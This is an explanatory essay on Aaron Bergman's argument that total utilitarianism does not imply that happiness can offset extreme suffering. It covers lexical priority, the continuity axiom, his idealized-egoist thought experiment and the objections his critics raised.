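# Aaron Bergman on utilitarianism, hedonism and the moral weight of suffering

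## Bergman's essays and the utilitarianism they start from

Total utilitarianism is the ethical view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter whose it is. Most total utilitarians conclude that enough happiness can make up for any suffering, however bad, because both go into the same sum. Aaron Bergman, a blogger and podcast host, accepts total utilitarianism but denies that this conclusion follows. He also makes the stronger claim that some suffering is so severe that no amount of happiness, for the sufferer or anyone else, could make up for it.

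Bergman writes on Substack, on LessWrong (a discussion site about reasoning and AI) and on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. He also hosts the podcast Pigeon Hour. In 2021 he posted short essays on LessWrong about Wikipedia, hypocrisy and the purpose of books, and occasionally about ethics. In 2023 he posted a panel discussion on AI consciousness. He has developed his argument about suffering just as informally, through forum posts and recorded debates, and some of its most persistent critics are his friends.

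### How the view developed

The view began as an exercise in criticism. In 2022 Training for Good ran a Red Teaming Challenge, in which teams picked an idea that effective altruists rely on and argued against it. One suggested topic was the claim that reducing the risk of human extinction has positive expected value, which Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz had defended in an essay. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues argued against that claim in *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*. Bergman's section was titled "A case for 'suffering-leaning ethics'", and he later put it on his own blog with minor changes. He was still defending it three years later, which suggests he meant what he wrote, even though the team had committed itself to the critical side before doing much of the research.

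In that section, Bergman criticized an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer in effective altruism, that a modest benefit can justify a small enough risk of something arbitrarily horrible. Multiplying both sides by a large number implies that a large enough benefit can justify the horror itself. Bergman reports that he at first accepted this grudgingly, assuming that evolution had left his brain unfit to reason about such quantities and that a wiser being would see that it was right. Later he decided that nobody had given a compelling argument for it, and that without one people should trust their intuition that some harms are too great to justify.

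In 2023 he debated the thesis on Pigeon Hour with Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher who thinks that pleasure can always make up for suffering. Another debate followed on 10 September 2024, according to MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Pigeon Hour*. Bergman and his friend Max Alexander argued for almost two hours, and Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse of the podcast Consistently Candid moderated.

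The fullest statement is *Utilitarians Should Accept that Some Suffering Cannot be "Offset"*, which Bergman posted on the EA Forum in October 2025. He entered it in a competition on the book *Essays on Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most, or very greatly, in deciding what to do now. By then he had separated a logical claim from a metaphysical one. The logical claim is that the premises of total utilitarianism do not entail that happiness can make up for any suffering, however severe. The metaphysical claim is that happiness in fact cannot make up for some suffering. In 2022 he had combined the two in a single argument, with the lack of a proof for the opposing view as one premise and the intuition about terrible harms as another. Separating them lets a reader who lacks the intuition still accept the logical claim.

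### The five premises

Bergman gives the name Utilitarian Core to five premises which, on his account, make up total utilitarianism:

1. Consequentialism: the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. If a lie spares a dying man some pointless fear and has no other effect, the fact that it was a lie does not count against it.
2. Hedonic welfarism: only the pleasure and suffering of sentient beings matter in themselves. A painting in a sealed vault that nobody will ever see, remember or take comfort in adds no value to the world.
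3. Impartiality: wellbeing matters the same regardless of whose it is. An hour of a given pain is as bad for a pig as for one's sister.
4. Summation: the value of a state of affairs comes from putting together the wellbeing of the individuals in it. If two people have the same toothache, that is worse than if one of them has it.
5. Maximization: the best world is the one with the most wellbeing in total. If one flood defence would spare a hundred families and another, alike in every other way, a hundred and ten, the better outcome is the one with a hundred and ten.

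Bergman's list of premises is close to the standard one. In *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, Alexander takes four premises from a textbook by Richard Yetter Chappell, Darius Meissner and William MacAskill. Bergman's list has the same four and adds maximization. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* divides the same view into eleven parts, and Bergman regards that version as equivalent to his own.

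Alexander reads "summation" in the fourth premise as arithmetic, in which a large negative number plus an even larger positive number is positive. Bergman means something looser. He requires a way of combining people's welfare that treats everyone alike and in which more welfare for anyone makes the total better. He leaves open whether the things combined behave like ordinary numbers. He calls the assumption that they do the representation premise, and his logical claim depends on it.

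### Offsetting and lexical priority

In this debate, offsetting suffering means adding enough happiness to make an outcome that contains it good overall. Alexander's example is an offer of $1,000 to anyone who agrees to take a fairly hard punch. The money does not erase the pain, but the enjoyable things it buys may make the deal worth taking. Similarly, in everyday morality, a person who forgot a friend's birthday can make up for it with an especially thoughtful card. Utilitarian offsetting goes further, because the happiness can go to strangers instead of the person who suffered.

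Offsetting in this sense differs from choosing the lesser evil. Filan asked Bergman whether any amount of pleasure could have offset the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bergman guessed that it could, though he said he knew little about how painful the deaths were. He added that people usually defend the bombings by pointing to the suffering an invasion of Japan would have caused, and that his thesis does not bear directly on a choice between two bad options. He can accept causing terrible suffering to prevent more of it, but not to create happiness.

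Unlimited offsetting leads to what philosophers call the very repugnant conclusion: a world with many people in agony can be better than a world of flourishing people, if it also has enough lives barely worth living. Ball (2022), in *Biting the (Philosophical) Bullet*, quotes a numerical version from Karnofsky. World D has 10^18 flourishing, happy people. World E has 10^18 people who suffer horribly and a larger number, N, of people whose lives are mediocre but worth living. If, for illustration, each flourishing life has a value of 100, each horrible life −100 and each mediocre life 1, then World D totals 10^20 and World E totals N − 10^20, so E is better when N exceeds 2 × 10^20. With other values, a large enough N would still make E better, as long as every life has a finite value and the mediocre ones count for more than zero.

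A theory can avoid this result by giving one value lexical priority over another, so that no amount of the lower value outweighs any amount of the higher. The term comes from dictionaries, where every word beginning with A appears before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Alexander illustrates it with a theory on which society must be truly just before anyone tries to make it happier. Bergman gives this priority to preventing the worst suffering. In the simplest version, one compares two worlds by how much of that suffering they contain, and everything else, including ordinary pain and all happiness, counts only if they tie.

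Lexical priority is different from giving suffering a heavy weight. Reducing Suffering's *Is My Suffering Focus a Bias* considers a "weak" negative utilitarianism in which it takes ten units of happiness to offset one unit of suffering. At that rate, by the page's estimate, human life as a whole contains more bad than good. Yet the happiness of a large enough population of contented people can still offset any agony. Raising the rate to a million to one would only increase the population required.

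### Hedonism and moral realism

Bergman is a hedonist in the philosophical sense, meaning he thinks only pleasure and suffering have value in themselves. Although he starts from hedonism, he was 95% confident in 2022 that his argument would still hold under another account of wellbeing, such as life satisfaction or "flourishing".

Bergman told Filan that preferences have no intrinsic value. He gave an example that he credited, from memory, to the essayist Brian Tomasik, in which a pig in extreme pain may still not want to die. Bergman thinks this shows that a being can be wrong about what would be good for it. He added that his brain stem would work to keep his heart beating even if that did nothing for his happiness, and that this effort would not make heartbeats valuable.

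Filan also denied that preferences have intrinsic value, but thought ethics is ultimately the question of what a person would prefer if they understood things really clearly. The answer might turn out to be hedonic utilitarianism, if people on reflection want living things to feel as much pleasure as possible, whatever those beings themselves want.

Both men call themselves moral realists, meaning that they think some moral questions have objectively right answers. Bergman described his realism as a weak version, on which normative statements need not be true but possible states of the world can be ranked as objectively better or worse. Such a ranking doesn't show how much better one state is than another. Someone who accepts only the ranking is therefore not committed to saying that torture is some definite number of times worse than a paper cut, a kind of claim Bergman thinks utilitarians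 make too readily.

Filan and Bergman disagreed about what evolution implies for morality. Filan argued that morality is what people's moral intuitions amount to when fully worked out, and since evolution produced those intuitions, an evolutionary explanation of a strong desire is some evidence that acting on it is rational. Bergman answered that evolution does not respond to moral reasons. He found it a strange coincidence that people came to care about happiness and suffering, which he thought were what matters. Filan asked him to imagine aliens who evolved to care about paperclips in the same way and who congratulate themselves on their luck. Filan said these aliens would not disagree with humans about any proposition, because they would be talking about paperclips and not about goodness. Bergman could accept aliens who merely make paperclips, but he thought they would be mistaken if they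 believed paperclips were intrinsically good. Filan's position more easily explains how people could come to know moral truths at all, and Bergman admitted that the coincidence "weirded out" even him.

### The idealized hedonic egoist

If people can be wrong about what is good for them, their actual choices are poor evidence of how much suffering matters. Bergman therefore imagines a better chooser, which he calls the idealized hedonic egoist. This being makes no logical errors, can process any amount of information, and knows exactly what every possible experience would feel like. It cares only about its own pleasure and suffering, in exact proportion to how good or bad they are. Bergman describes an earlier version in the 2022 section, where he also says that it has no leftover evolutionary instincts and that no drug could make it "want" to be tortured.

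Bergman uses an egoist as a guide to morality, stipulating that it will live every life in the outcome it chooses. He calls this arrangement experiential totalization. Suppose that in one outcome Ann spends a day in bed with a migraine while Ben has the best day of his holiday, and that in another both have an ordinary day. The utilitarian asks which outcome is better, counting Ann and Ben equally, while the egoist asks which it would rather live through, knowing that it will be both of them. The egoist will experience all the pleasure and suffering in the outcome, which covers everything that has value under hedonic welfarism. Since it lives both days, it has no reason to favour Ann's over Ben's, and it wants the best total for itself. It therefore chooses the same outcome as the utilitarian.

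A person who thinks it matters morally that the sufferer and the beneficiary are different people will object to this device, because it turns them into one person. But that objection counts against total utilitarianism in general, and Bergman is addressing readers who already accept that view.

Bergman accepts that his own choices may differ from the egoist's. In 2022 he gave the example of jumping into a cold lake to swim with friends. He might lack the nerve to jump even though he believed the swim would be worth it, or he might jump and find the water so cold that the pain outweighed the fun. The egoist makes neither mistake. Bergman wrote that its choices represent either what one's own preferences would be in an ideal form or what is morally good, all else equal, depending on one's view of what morality is. The first reading would suit Filan and the second is closer to Bergman's realism,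 so both could use the thought experiment without agreeing on why it works. Bergman mainly uses it to ask whether any amount of later bliss would lead the egoist to accept decades of torture.

### Relatives of the view

Introducing the 2023 debate, Bergman called his position uncommon and wrote, "I don't know of anyone else who holds it." But in May 2022 the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen had published a working paper, *The weight of suffering*, with a very similar conclusion. Mogensen shows that some plausible principles for comparing populations together imply that some suffering is so deep that no amount of wellbeing can compensate for it. One key premise is that however many good lives are added, the outcome is worse if enough lives not worth living are added with them. Mogensen then considers whether to accept the conclusion. Bergman's argument starts instead from a choice that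 he thinks a rational being would make.

Many views are more loosely related to Bergman's. The EA Forum's *Suffering-focused ethics* page uses the term for any view that gives primary moral importance to alleviating suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of why I'm not a negative utilitarian* counts G. E. Moore and Karl Popper among the philosophers who weigh suffering more heavily than happiness, and holds that such an asymmetry has more support in academic philosophy than strict symmetry does. The Center argues for suffering-focused views, so it is not a neutral source on how much support they have. Most of these philosophers would not help Bergman's case much anyway, since a philosopher can give suffering extra weight and still think that all of it can be offset.

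When the 2025 essay came out, one commenter objected that a theory on which no good can offset certain harms is not utilitarian and should be called deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong whatever their results. Another replied that the theory was lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism. The second label fits better, because Bergman judges acts only by their consequences and would cause extreme suffering if doing so meant less of it overall.

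The label also covers theories that work differently from Bergman's. The EA Forum post *Against Negative Utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher Simon Knutsson on a version in which each addition of happiness is worth less than the one before, so that its total value can never exceed a ceiling of, say, a million units. No amount of happiness could then offset suffering with a disvalue of two million units, even though every quantity is finite. Bergman puts no such ceiling on the value of happiness. He holds that the amount needed to offset suffering grows without limit as the suffering approaches a threshold, and that no amount is enough at or above that threshold.

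"Negative utilitarianism" by itself usually means a simpler doctrine, that only suffering counts or that reducing it always comes before increasing happiness. Bergman separated himself from this in 2022, when he predicted that negative utilitarians would agree with some of his reasoning but would not find the whole argument compelling. In the cold lake example, if only suffering counts, the fun of the swim can't justify the shock of the water, and the swimmer should stay on the bank unless staying there would be even more unpleasant. Bergman thinks the fun can make the shock worthwhile.

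| View | Can enough happiness offset a mild pain? | Can enough happiness offset extreme suffering? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard total utilitarianism | Yes | Yes |
| Weak negative utilitarianism at ten to one | Yes, at ten times the amount | Yes, at ten times the amount |
| Bergman's view | Yes | No |
| Negative utilitarianism that counts only suffering | No | No |

Alexander doubts that the view in the third row stays distinct from the one in the fourth. If many small pains can add up to a total that can't be offset, then in a world as large as this one the total has probably passed that point already, and beyond it the two views have the same practical implications. Alexander calls the third-row view "Negative Utilitarianism With Extra Steps".

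## Whether total utilitarianism implies that happiness can offset any suffering

Many utilitarians treat offsetting as simple arithmetic. In Bergman's illustration, a week of torture has a value of −2 billion and a nice day at the beach has a value of 15, so 133,333,334 such days bring the total above zero. Bergman's logical claim is that the five premises are not enough to justify this calculation, because they leave open what kind of quantity welfare is.

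The representation premise fills the gap by putting all welfare on a single scale where people's contributions add up. On that scale, every bad has an opposite good of the same size, and enough copies of any good, however small, exceed any other good, however large. Mathematicians call this last feature the Archimedean property. Distances have it too, since enough one-centimetre steps will cross any continent.

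It then follows that happiness can offset any suffering. Any suffering has a good that is its exact opposite. Enough copies of a small pleasure exceed that good, so adding them to the suffering makes the total positive.

Bergman tentatively thinks that the number of people and the felt duration of an experience behave like real numbers, so that fifty people enjoying a massage is exactly 25% better than forty. But he doubts that intensity does. Someone who says that torture is 1,000 or 1,000,000 times worse than a pinprick is assuming that intensity behaves this way, which Bergman thinks needs an argument.

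### A ranking without offsetting

Premises don't entail a conclusion if there is a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. Bergman gives such a case in a footnote. He represents each world by a pair of whole numbers, (S, H). S counts instances of catastrophic suffering and is never negative. H records everything else, with ordinary pleasures as positive and ordinary pains as negative. The world with the lower S is better, and if two worlds have the same S, the one with the higher H is better.

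Suppose Ann's life is (0, 40), Ben's is (0, −15) and Cara's is (1, 60). Each number is summed separately across people. Ann and Ben together make (0, 25), which is better than an empty world at (0, 0), so Ann's happiness offsets Ben's pain. Adding Cara gives (1, 85), which is worse than (0, 0). Even (1, 1,000,000,000,000) would be worse than (0, 0), because the second number counts only when the worlds have the same S, the first number.

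This ranking fits the five premises. Only pleasure and suffering count, and the total doesn't depend on who has which life. Raising anyone's H or lowering anyone's S improves the total. Any two worlds can be compared, so a utilitarian can look for the best one.

The example doesn't show that any real experience belongs in S, since an implausible ranking that used S to count stubbed toes would fit the premises equally well.

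Bergman's other main model uses the hyperreals, a number system that adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the real numbers and keeps the usual arithmetic. If Ω is an infinitely large number and catastrophic suffering has the value −Ω, a world at −Ω + 1000 is better than one at −Ω. Extra happiness still matters, but no finite amount brings the total up to zero. Replacing each pair (S, H) with −SΩ + H gives the same ranking as before.

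But the hyperreals also contain +Ω. If some form of bliss had that value, it would offset one instance of catastrophic suffering. An infinite number of ordinary happy lives could also offset it. The model therefore rules out offsetting only if no happiness is itself infinitely good. The pairs avoid this problem by stipulation, because no life can have a negative S.

Bergman considers a possible "divine bliss" worth more than any amount of ordinary happiness. He answers that it need not offset eternal torture, since good and bad experiences might have separate structures. One could rank worlds first by catastrophic suffering, then by divine bliss, then by everything else. Both this order and one that puts divine bliss first are consistent, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either.

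### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Defenders of offsetting sometimes reply that rational choice under risk already puts welfare on the real number line. They appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about gambles, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Applied to ethics, it has four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.
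2. Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. Continuity: for any good, middling and terrible outcome, some gamble between the good and the terrible is exactly as good as the middling one.
4. Independence: mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options does not change which is better.

If a ranking satisfies all four, every outcome can be given a real number so that the better option always has the higher expected value, meaning the average weighted by probability. Continuity fixes the numbers. Suppose the good outcome is 1 and the terrible one is 0. If the middling outcome is exactly as good as a 90% chance of the good one and a 10% chance of the terrible one, its number is 0.9.

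The utilitarian blogger Matthew Adelstein raised this theorem against Bergman a few years before the 2025 essay. Bergman replied that it yields only an ordinal scale, which ranks outcomes without measuring the distances between them, like finishing positions in a race. In 2025 he called that reply "totally incorrect". The theorem yields a cardinal scale, on which distances have meaning, so the middling outcome above is nine-tenths of the way from terrible to good. A commenter on the 2023 debate with Filan had already pointed to a better answer, that someone with Bergman's view can deny continuity.

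That is now his position. Let the good world be (0, 100), the mediocre one (0, 1) and the terrible one (1, 0). A gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of the terrible world, and otherwise the good one, has an expected value of (0.000001, 99.9999). That is worse than (0, 1), because 0.000001 is more than zero. The same is true of any other positive chance of the terrible world. With no chance of it, the gamble is the good world, which is better than the mediocre one. So no gamble between the good and terrible worlds is exactly as good as the mediocre one.

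Thomas Kwa, commenting on the essay, pointed out that Bergman's wording of continuity was not a standard one. It required that, at some probability strictly between 0 and 1, the gamble be exactly as good as the middling outcome. A common alternative uses inequalities, one of which requires the gamble to be better than the middling outcome when the chance of the terrible outcome is small enough. Bergman agreed that he had been sloppy, since his wording implies the alternative only if independence is also assumed. The correction does not affect his argument, because he thinks no chance of catastrophic suffering is small enough and so rejects the alternative too.

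Bergman concedes slightly too much to his opponents when he writes that real-valued utility implies offsetting. The value of happiness can be a real number and still have a ceiling, as in the theory Knutsson describes, and then happiness can't offset suffering beyond that ceiling. Offsetting follows only if each extra happy life also adds the same amount of value. Total utilitarians generally accept that, which is why continuity matters so much in an argument with them.

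### What remains without continuity

Most of the theory still holds without continuity. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved a version of the theorem that doesn't assume it, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates. If a ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, its utilities are lists of numbers, ranked in dictionary order. Ordinary utilities are lists with one entry, and Bergman's pairs are lists with two. According to Nakamura, Hausner's own axioms allow infinitely long lists. So anyone who keeps the other three axioms must either accept continuity or rank some things lexically.

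A theorist can also keep continuity for ordinary outcomes. The axioms in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* require continuity only within a basic class of outcomes and place others incommensurably higher. This resembles what Bergman needs, since he does not object to gambles between a headache and a holiday.

Value can still be summed, too. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if individuals and society all follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) proves a much more general version. For a finite population and a social ranking that suitably respects individual ones, social value is still a sum, but the terms may be vectors instead of real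 numbers. This supports the logical claim better than Bergman's example does, because he assumes that pairs add up, while the theorem derives a sum from other principles.

Bergman also argues that rejecting continuity does not make a person exploitable. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up back where she started with less money. A person who ranks worlds by pairs can't be exploited this way, because her ranking is transitive. She might give up a vast amount of ordinary happiness to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture, but by her own standards she gains from the trade.

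One commenter argued that Bergman's position was contradictory if he also thought that enough moderate suffering is worse than a little intense suffering. To simplify, suppose that a million bad headaches are worse than an hour of agony and that some amount of happiness would offset the headaches. The same happiness must then offset the agony, which is less bad. Bergman answered that he does not think any amount of moderate suffering is worse than the agony. That removes the contradiction and is consistent with the pairs, where (0, −1,000,000,000,000) is better than (1, 0). But he now has to defend this claim about how pains compare, which many people will find harder to accept than his claim about happiness.

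### Tiny chances of agony

Continuity is attractive partly because people seem to rely on it whenever they risk something terrible for a modest pleasure. In 2023, Filan made this point with a gamble that offered a 1% chance of excruciating suffering and a 99% chance of wonderful pleasures. He said that, however bad the possible outcome, he would accept such a gamble if the risk were small enough and the rewards good enough.

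Bergman said he would definitely refuse the gamble at a 1% chance of the bad outcome. He was "kind of 50 50" at one in a million, where the bad outcome was the life of one of the worst-off factory-farmed animals. At one in 100 trillion, his first reaction was that the bad outcome was not going to happen. Accepting the gamble at any of these odds over a safe, mediocre outcome would contradict his own thesis. He said he trusted his intuitions more when he imagined one person suffering while 100 trillion were happy.

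Filan found this strange, because people have much more practice with gambles. They go to beaches where there might be a shark and restaurants that might give them food poisoning, but they rarely decide whether to poison one person for the benefit of ninety-nine others. His point is stronger for familiar risks than for a risk of one in 100 trillion, which nobody has practice judging, but Bergman's thesis applies to familiar risks too. Bergman replied that staying at home might not be safer than going to the beach. But staying alive always carries some risk of agony, and he admitted that his reasoning seemed to favour death for someone who could help nobody else and was certain to feel nothing afterwards. He said he would not act on this, and counted it against his argument.

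By 2025 Bergman no longer wavered. He wrote that people ought to pursue any reduction, however small, in the probability of suffering beyond the threshold, and that he had tried and failed to talk himself out of this view. He argues that a 1-in-10-billion chance of a lifetime of torture, together with one guaranteed blissful life, is good if and only if one lifetime of torture together with 10 billion blissful lives is good, because the second combination multiplies both parts of the first by 10 billion. He thinks the second combination is bad, so he concludes that the first is bad too.

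If a blissful life counts as 1, the gamble is the pair (0.0000000001, 1), and multiplying by 10 billion gives (1, 10,000,000,000). This step is valid for anyone who ranks gambles by expected value, including most total utilitarians. It does not describe 10 billion people each taking the gamble independently, because there would then be about a 37% chance that nobody was tortured. A critic could reject the step by ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off, but such a rule generally conflicts with the independence axiom.

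The equivalence doesn't settle which judgement to give up. Karnofsky used the same multiplication in the other direction, starting from the thought that the small gamble is acceptable, and Filan could do the same. Bergman admits some discomfort, because his brain "really wants to round astronomically unlikely probabilities to zero". He adds that on some theories of physics, every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the universe, so a tiny probability of suffering means that somebody actually experiences it.

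His position makes ordinary happiness almost irrelevant to decisions. One commenter used the example of choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. On Bergman's view, one should first work out which flavour carries less expected extreme suffering, and consider taste only if the two are exactly equal. Another commenter noted that with precise probabilities, two options will almost never be exactly equal, so although the pairs include H, S would nearly always determine the choice in practice. This is a serious problem for the view, but it is compatible with the logical claim, since a ranking can be consistent and still lead to bad decisions.

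### What "sum" means

A more direct objection is that "summing" welfare already means adding real numbers. Alexander reads the fourth premise this way and writes in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* that offsetting follows from it. The commenter who wanted to call Bergman's theory deontology accepted the five premises but strengthened the fourth to map welfare onto something like the real numbers. They were inclined to define utilitarianism as the view that enough good can offset any bad.

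On that definition, Bergman's theory is not utilitarian. But he says he is interested in what follows from the premises, not in how people should use words. If the fourth premise includes the real numbers, anyone who argues for utilitarianism has to argue for using them too. It is not enough to say that everyone's welfare matters equally or that more of it is better.

Philosophers have not agreed on the stricter meaning either. In *The Sum of Well-Being* (2023), Nebel asks whether wellbeing can be summed at all. The masses of two objects add up to the mass of both together, but there seems to be no such thing as the sum of a diamond's hardness and a piece of talc's. In *Totalism Without Repugnance* (2022), Nebel defines totalism as the view that the better distribution is the one with the greater sum of wellbeing, then develops a version with a lexical threshold. This version avoids both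 the repugnant conclusion, that enough mediocre lives would be better than any number of excellent ones, and a parallel conclusion about populations that suffer. Bergman suggests in a footnote that his argument might also let utilitarianism avoid the repugnant conclusion.

But Bergman's own definition of summation is too loose. Adding the square roots of people's welfare meets it, because this method treats everyone alike and counts every gain as an improvement. Two people with a welfare of 36 each score 12 together, while one person at 100 and another at 0 score 10. The method therefore ranks a total welfare of 72 above a total of 100, which no total utilitarian would accept. Bergman would do better to rely on the pairs, which do not depend on the loose definition because both of their parts add up in the ordinary way.

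### Whether every pair of worlds is comparable

Bergman gives up continuity but insists on completeness. In footnote 21 he calls rejecting completeness "essentially a nonstarter" in ethics, because people have to keep choosing between A and B whether or not they think the two are comparable. Anthony DiGiovanni objected in the comments that a forced choice does not show that the chosen option is better, since a person may pick arbitrarily or for some other reason.

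DiGiovanni also explained how being incomparable differs from being equally good. If A and B are equally good, then A plus one dollar is better than B, but if they are incomparable, A plus one dollar may still be incomparable to B. He borrowed an example about evidence from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, in which a detective has many conflicting clues about Smith and Jones, including 68 of 103 eyewitnesses who blame Smith. The detective is no more confident that one did it than the other. Learning that 69 eyewitnesses blame Smith, not 68, need not make the detective think Smith the more likely culprit, though it would if the two had seemed exactly equally likely.

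In footnote 8 of the same essay, Bergman says that the five premises do not entail "total comparability", which seems to conflict with his insistence on completeness. The two footnotes are consistent if completeness is an extra requirement that comes from the purpose of ethics. But then Bergman is adding a substantive assumption to the premises, which is what he criticizes other utilitarians for doing, and his argument from forced choice is not enough to justify that assumption.

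Denying completeness would help the logical claim, because offsetting could then fail in another way. A world with torture and enormous happiness might be neither better nor worse than an empty one. But it would weaken the metaphysical claim, because Bergman thinks such a world is worse. Denying completeness could also let him avoid a sharp line between levels of welfare. *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology* argues that lexical views about good lives must either rank some good life above any number of slightly worse ones or leave a great many populations incomparable. It adds that Archimedean views face a similar dilemma, so the dilemma alone is little reason to reject lexical priority.

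Bergman is therefore right that the five premises do not entail offsetting, unless "sum" already refers to real numbers. A utilitarian who wants the conclusion has to defend continuity or the representation premise separately, and could reasonably start with the everyday gambles that Filan described. Bergman, in turn, has to show that some real experience belongs in S. He wrote in 2022 that if God revealed that welfare fits on the real number line, "we would all be learning something new", but we would also learn something new if God revealed that it does not.

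## Whether some suffering is too severe to be offset, and where the line falls

Bergman's case that some real suffering belongs in S depends mostly on an imagined bargain. A being can have any amount of happiness, of any kind, until the end of the universe, if it first goes through 70 years of the worst conceivable torture. He asks readers to imagine burning, suffocation and the grief of a mother who watches her son fall into a canyon, all at once and with none of the relief that sometimes dulls real pain. The chooser is the idealized hedonic egoist, his perfectly rational and informed being that cares only about its own pleasure and suffering. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

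1. If the egoist would live every life in an outcome and would rather have no experience at all, the outcome is worse than nothing.
2. The egoist would rather have no experience at all than 70 years of the worst conceivable torture followed by any amount of happiness.
3. Therefore, no amount of happiness can offset 70 years of the worst conceivable torture.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Bergman says he would refuse the bargain and thinks he still would if he were ideally rational. He also imagines accepting it, looking back once the torture is over, and calling it "a terrible mistake". He describes this as an intuition pump, not a proof.

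In 2023 Bergman gave Filan a similar example, in which a genie offers him anything he wants if he also lives the life of every factory-farmed animal. He traced his refusal partly to a backpacking trip on which he went hungry for five days. At the time he made a point of remembering that the hunger was bad in a way he couldn't normally appreciate. Filan replied that a pain can be worse than people remember and still be offset by enough good. Bergman agreed, and said the memory explained his intuition but didn't justify it.

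### Packages of torture and happiness

Bergman also objects to what unlimited offsetting would recommend. Any moral theory may have to accept terrible suffering when the only alternative is worse. But if happiness can offset any suffering, a world where one being boils alive for a trillion years alongside enough happy beings is better than a world with none of them, even though the torture prevents nothing. Bergman reports that many of his utilitarian friends recoil from this conclusion and very few really embrace it.

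Their discomfort may come from a sense that the act is wrong rather than from a judgment about how good the outcome is. Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child, and many readers sympathize with the citizens who leave. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen suggests that these readers think the city wrongs the child by using her, since leaving does nothing to help her. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that she lives in a far-off country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would destroy that happiness. Bergman's talk of "creating torture chambers" could likewise make readers think of a wrongful act. The egoist's bargain is better evidence for his claim because nobody in it uses anyone else.

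### Reasons to distrust the refusal

The commenter who called Bergman's theory deontology would take the bargain "in a heartbeat". Bruce Tsai, a friend of Bergman's who had criticized earlier drafts, also thinks the egoist should accept. Bergman says he would be largely satisfied if his opponents disagreed with him only about this choice. He is more critical of people who would refuse but think their perfectly rational selves would accept. He thinks they are assuming they would keep their biases in a thought experiment designed to remove them.

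But the thought experiment removes biases only from the egoist, and the person predicting the egoist's choice still has an ordinary brain. Tsai supposes that Bergman finds it equally clear that he should refuse 10^10, 10^100 or 10^(10^10) years of bliss. Someone who could grasp these numbers would presumably find each offer much more tempting than the one before. If Bergman doesn't, he may be unable to tell whether no amount of bliss could compensate for the suffering or only a very large amount could.

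Tsai also thought that people might reasonably answer differently if the torture lasted 70 minutes or 70 billion years, if the torture and bliss happened in parallel, or if the bliss could go to others. Bergman answered that a human lifetime seemed a fair central case, though he couldn't justify this well, and that human brains aren't built to simulate parallel experiences. Tsai replied that vast amounts of bliss are hard to simulate too. This point seriously weakens the bargain as evidence, because people who struggle to imagine that much bliss would refuse whether or not some finite amount was enough to offset the torture.

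Bergman thinks that comfortable people fail to imagine agony, and that even those who have felt it cannot recreate it in memory. He therefore gives weight to testimony. One man with cluster headaches, which cause extreme pain around the eye, compares them to someone pushing a pencil into his eyeball without stopping. The man has thought of jumping off his building, but knows that the attacks will end. Bergman warns against treating his survival as evidence that his life is worth the pain, since no one can interview the people who killed themselves. Such reports are good evidence that comfortable people underestimate agony, but weaker evidence that no amount of happiness could offset it, because someone in agony is badly placed to imagine eons of bliss.

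Evolution might also explain the refusal. An animal can lose nearly all its chance of reproducing in seconds by being eaten, and no pleasure raises that chance by nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have made extreme pain feel more important than any pleasure, regardless of their actual value. Bergman accepts that this is some evidence against him, but replies that evolution also produced people's concern for friends and family, which reflection can refine into moral knowledge. That reply shows only that an evolved intuition may be true. In 2023 he distrusted his own reluctance to die because evolution would have produced it whether or not it was justified, and he has the same reason to distrust his horror of torture.

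### The compensation schedule

Even if the egoist would refuse 70 years of torture, that doesn't settle how severe suffering must be before happiness can't offset it. Bergman describes the approach to that threshold with a compensation schedule, a function that gives the amount of happiness needed to offset each level of suffering. He measures both with "instruments", physical quantities that rise as the experience gets more intense, such as activity in pain-signaling neurons. This lets people agree on which pain they are discussing before they argue about how much it matters.

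In this invented example, i is the level of suffering and the threshold is 5. Below the threshold, the happiness required to offset the suffering is i/(5 − i). At 5 and above, no amount is enough. The table compares this schedule with i², which has no threshold.

| Level of suffering (i) | Happiness required with a threshold at 5 | Happiness required under i² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4.9 | 49 | 24.01 |
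| 4.99 | 499 | 24.9001 |
| 5 | No finite amount | 25 |
| 100 | No finite amount | 10,000 |

Both schedules grow without bound, but i² is finite at every level. Bergman had written that a threshold becomes inevitable once the required happiness grows without bound. Kwa pointed out that this doesn't follow, and Bergman admitted a "straightforward error". A utilitarian can therefore agree that the happiness needed to offset suffering has no upper limit and still think that some finite amount is always enough.

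When Tsai asked why the schedule should shoot up towards infinity, Bergman said this seemed the most natural way to connect paper cuts, which happiness can offset, with torture, which he thinks it can't. The schedule therefore assumes the result of the torture bargain and adds no evidence for it.

Bergman thinks the radical part of his view concerns suffering below the threshold, which might take 10^(10^10) happy lives to offset. The universe can hold only a limited amount of happiness, so some suffering would be impossible to offset in practice, even though a finite amount of happiness would be enough in theory. In the example, if the most happiness possible were 49, nothing could offset suffering above 4.9. Tsai answered that suffering has a physical limit too. If no nervous system could suffer beyond 4.8, the threshold would never apply to anyone.

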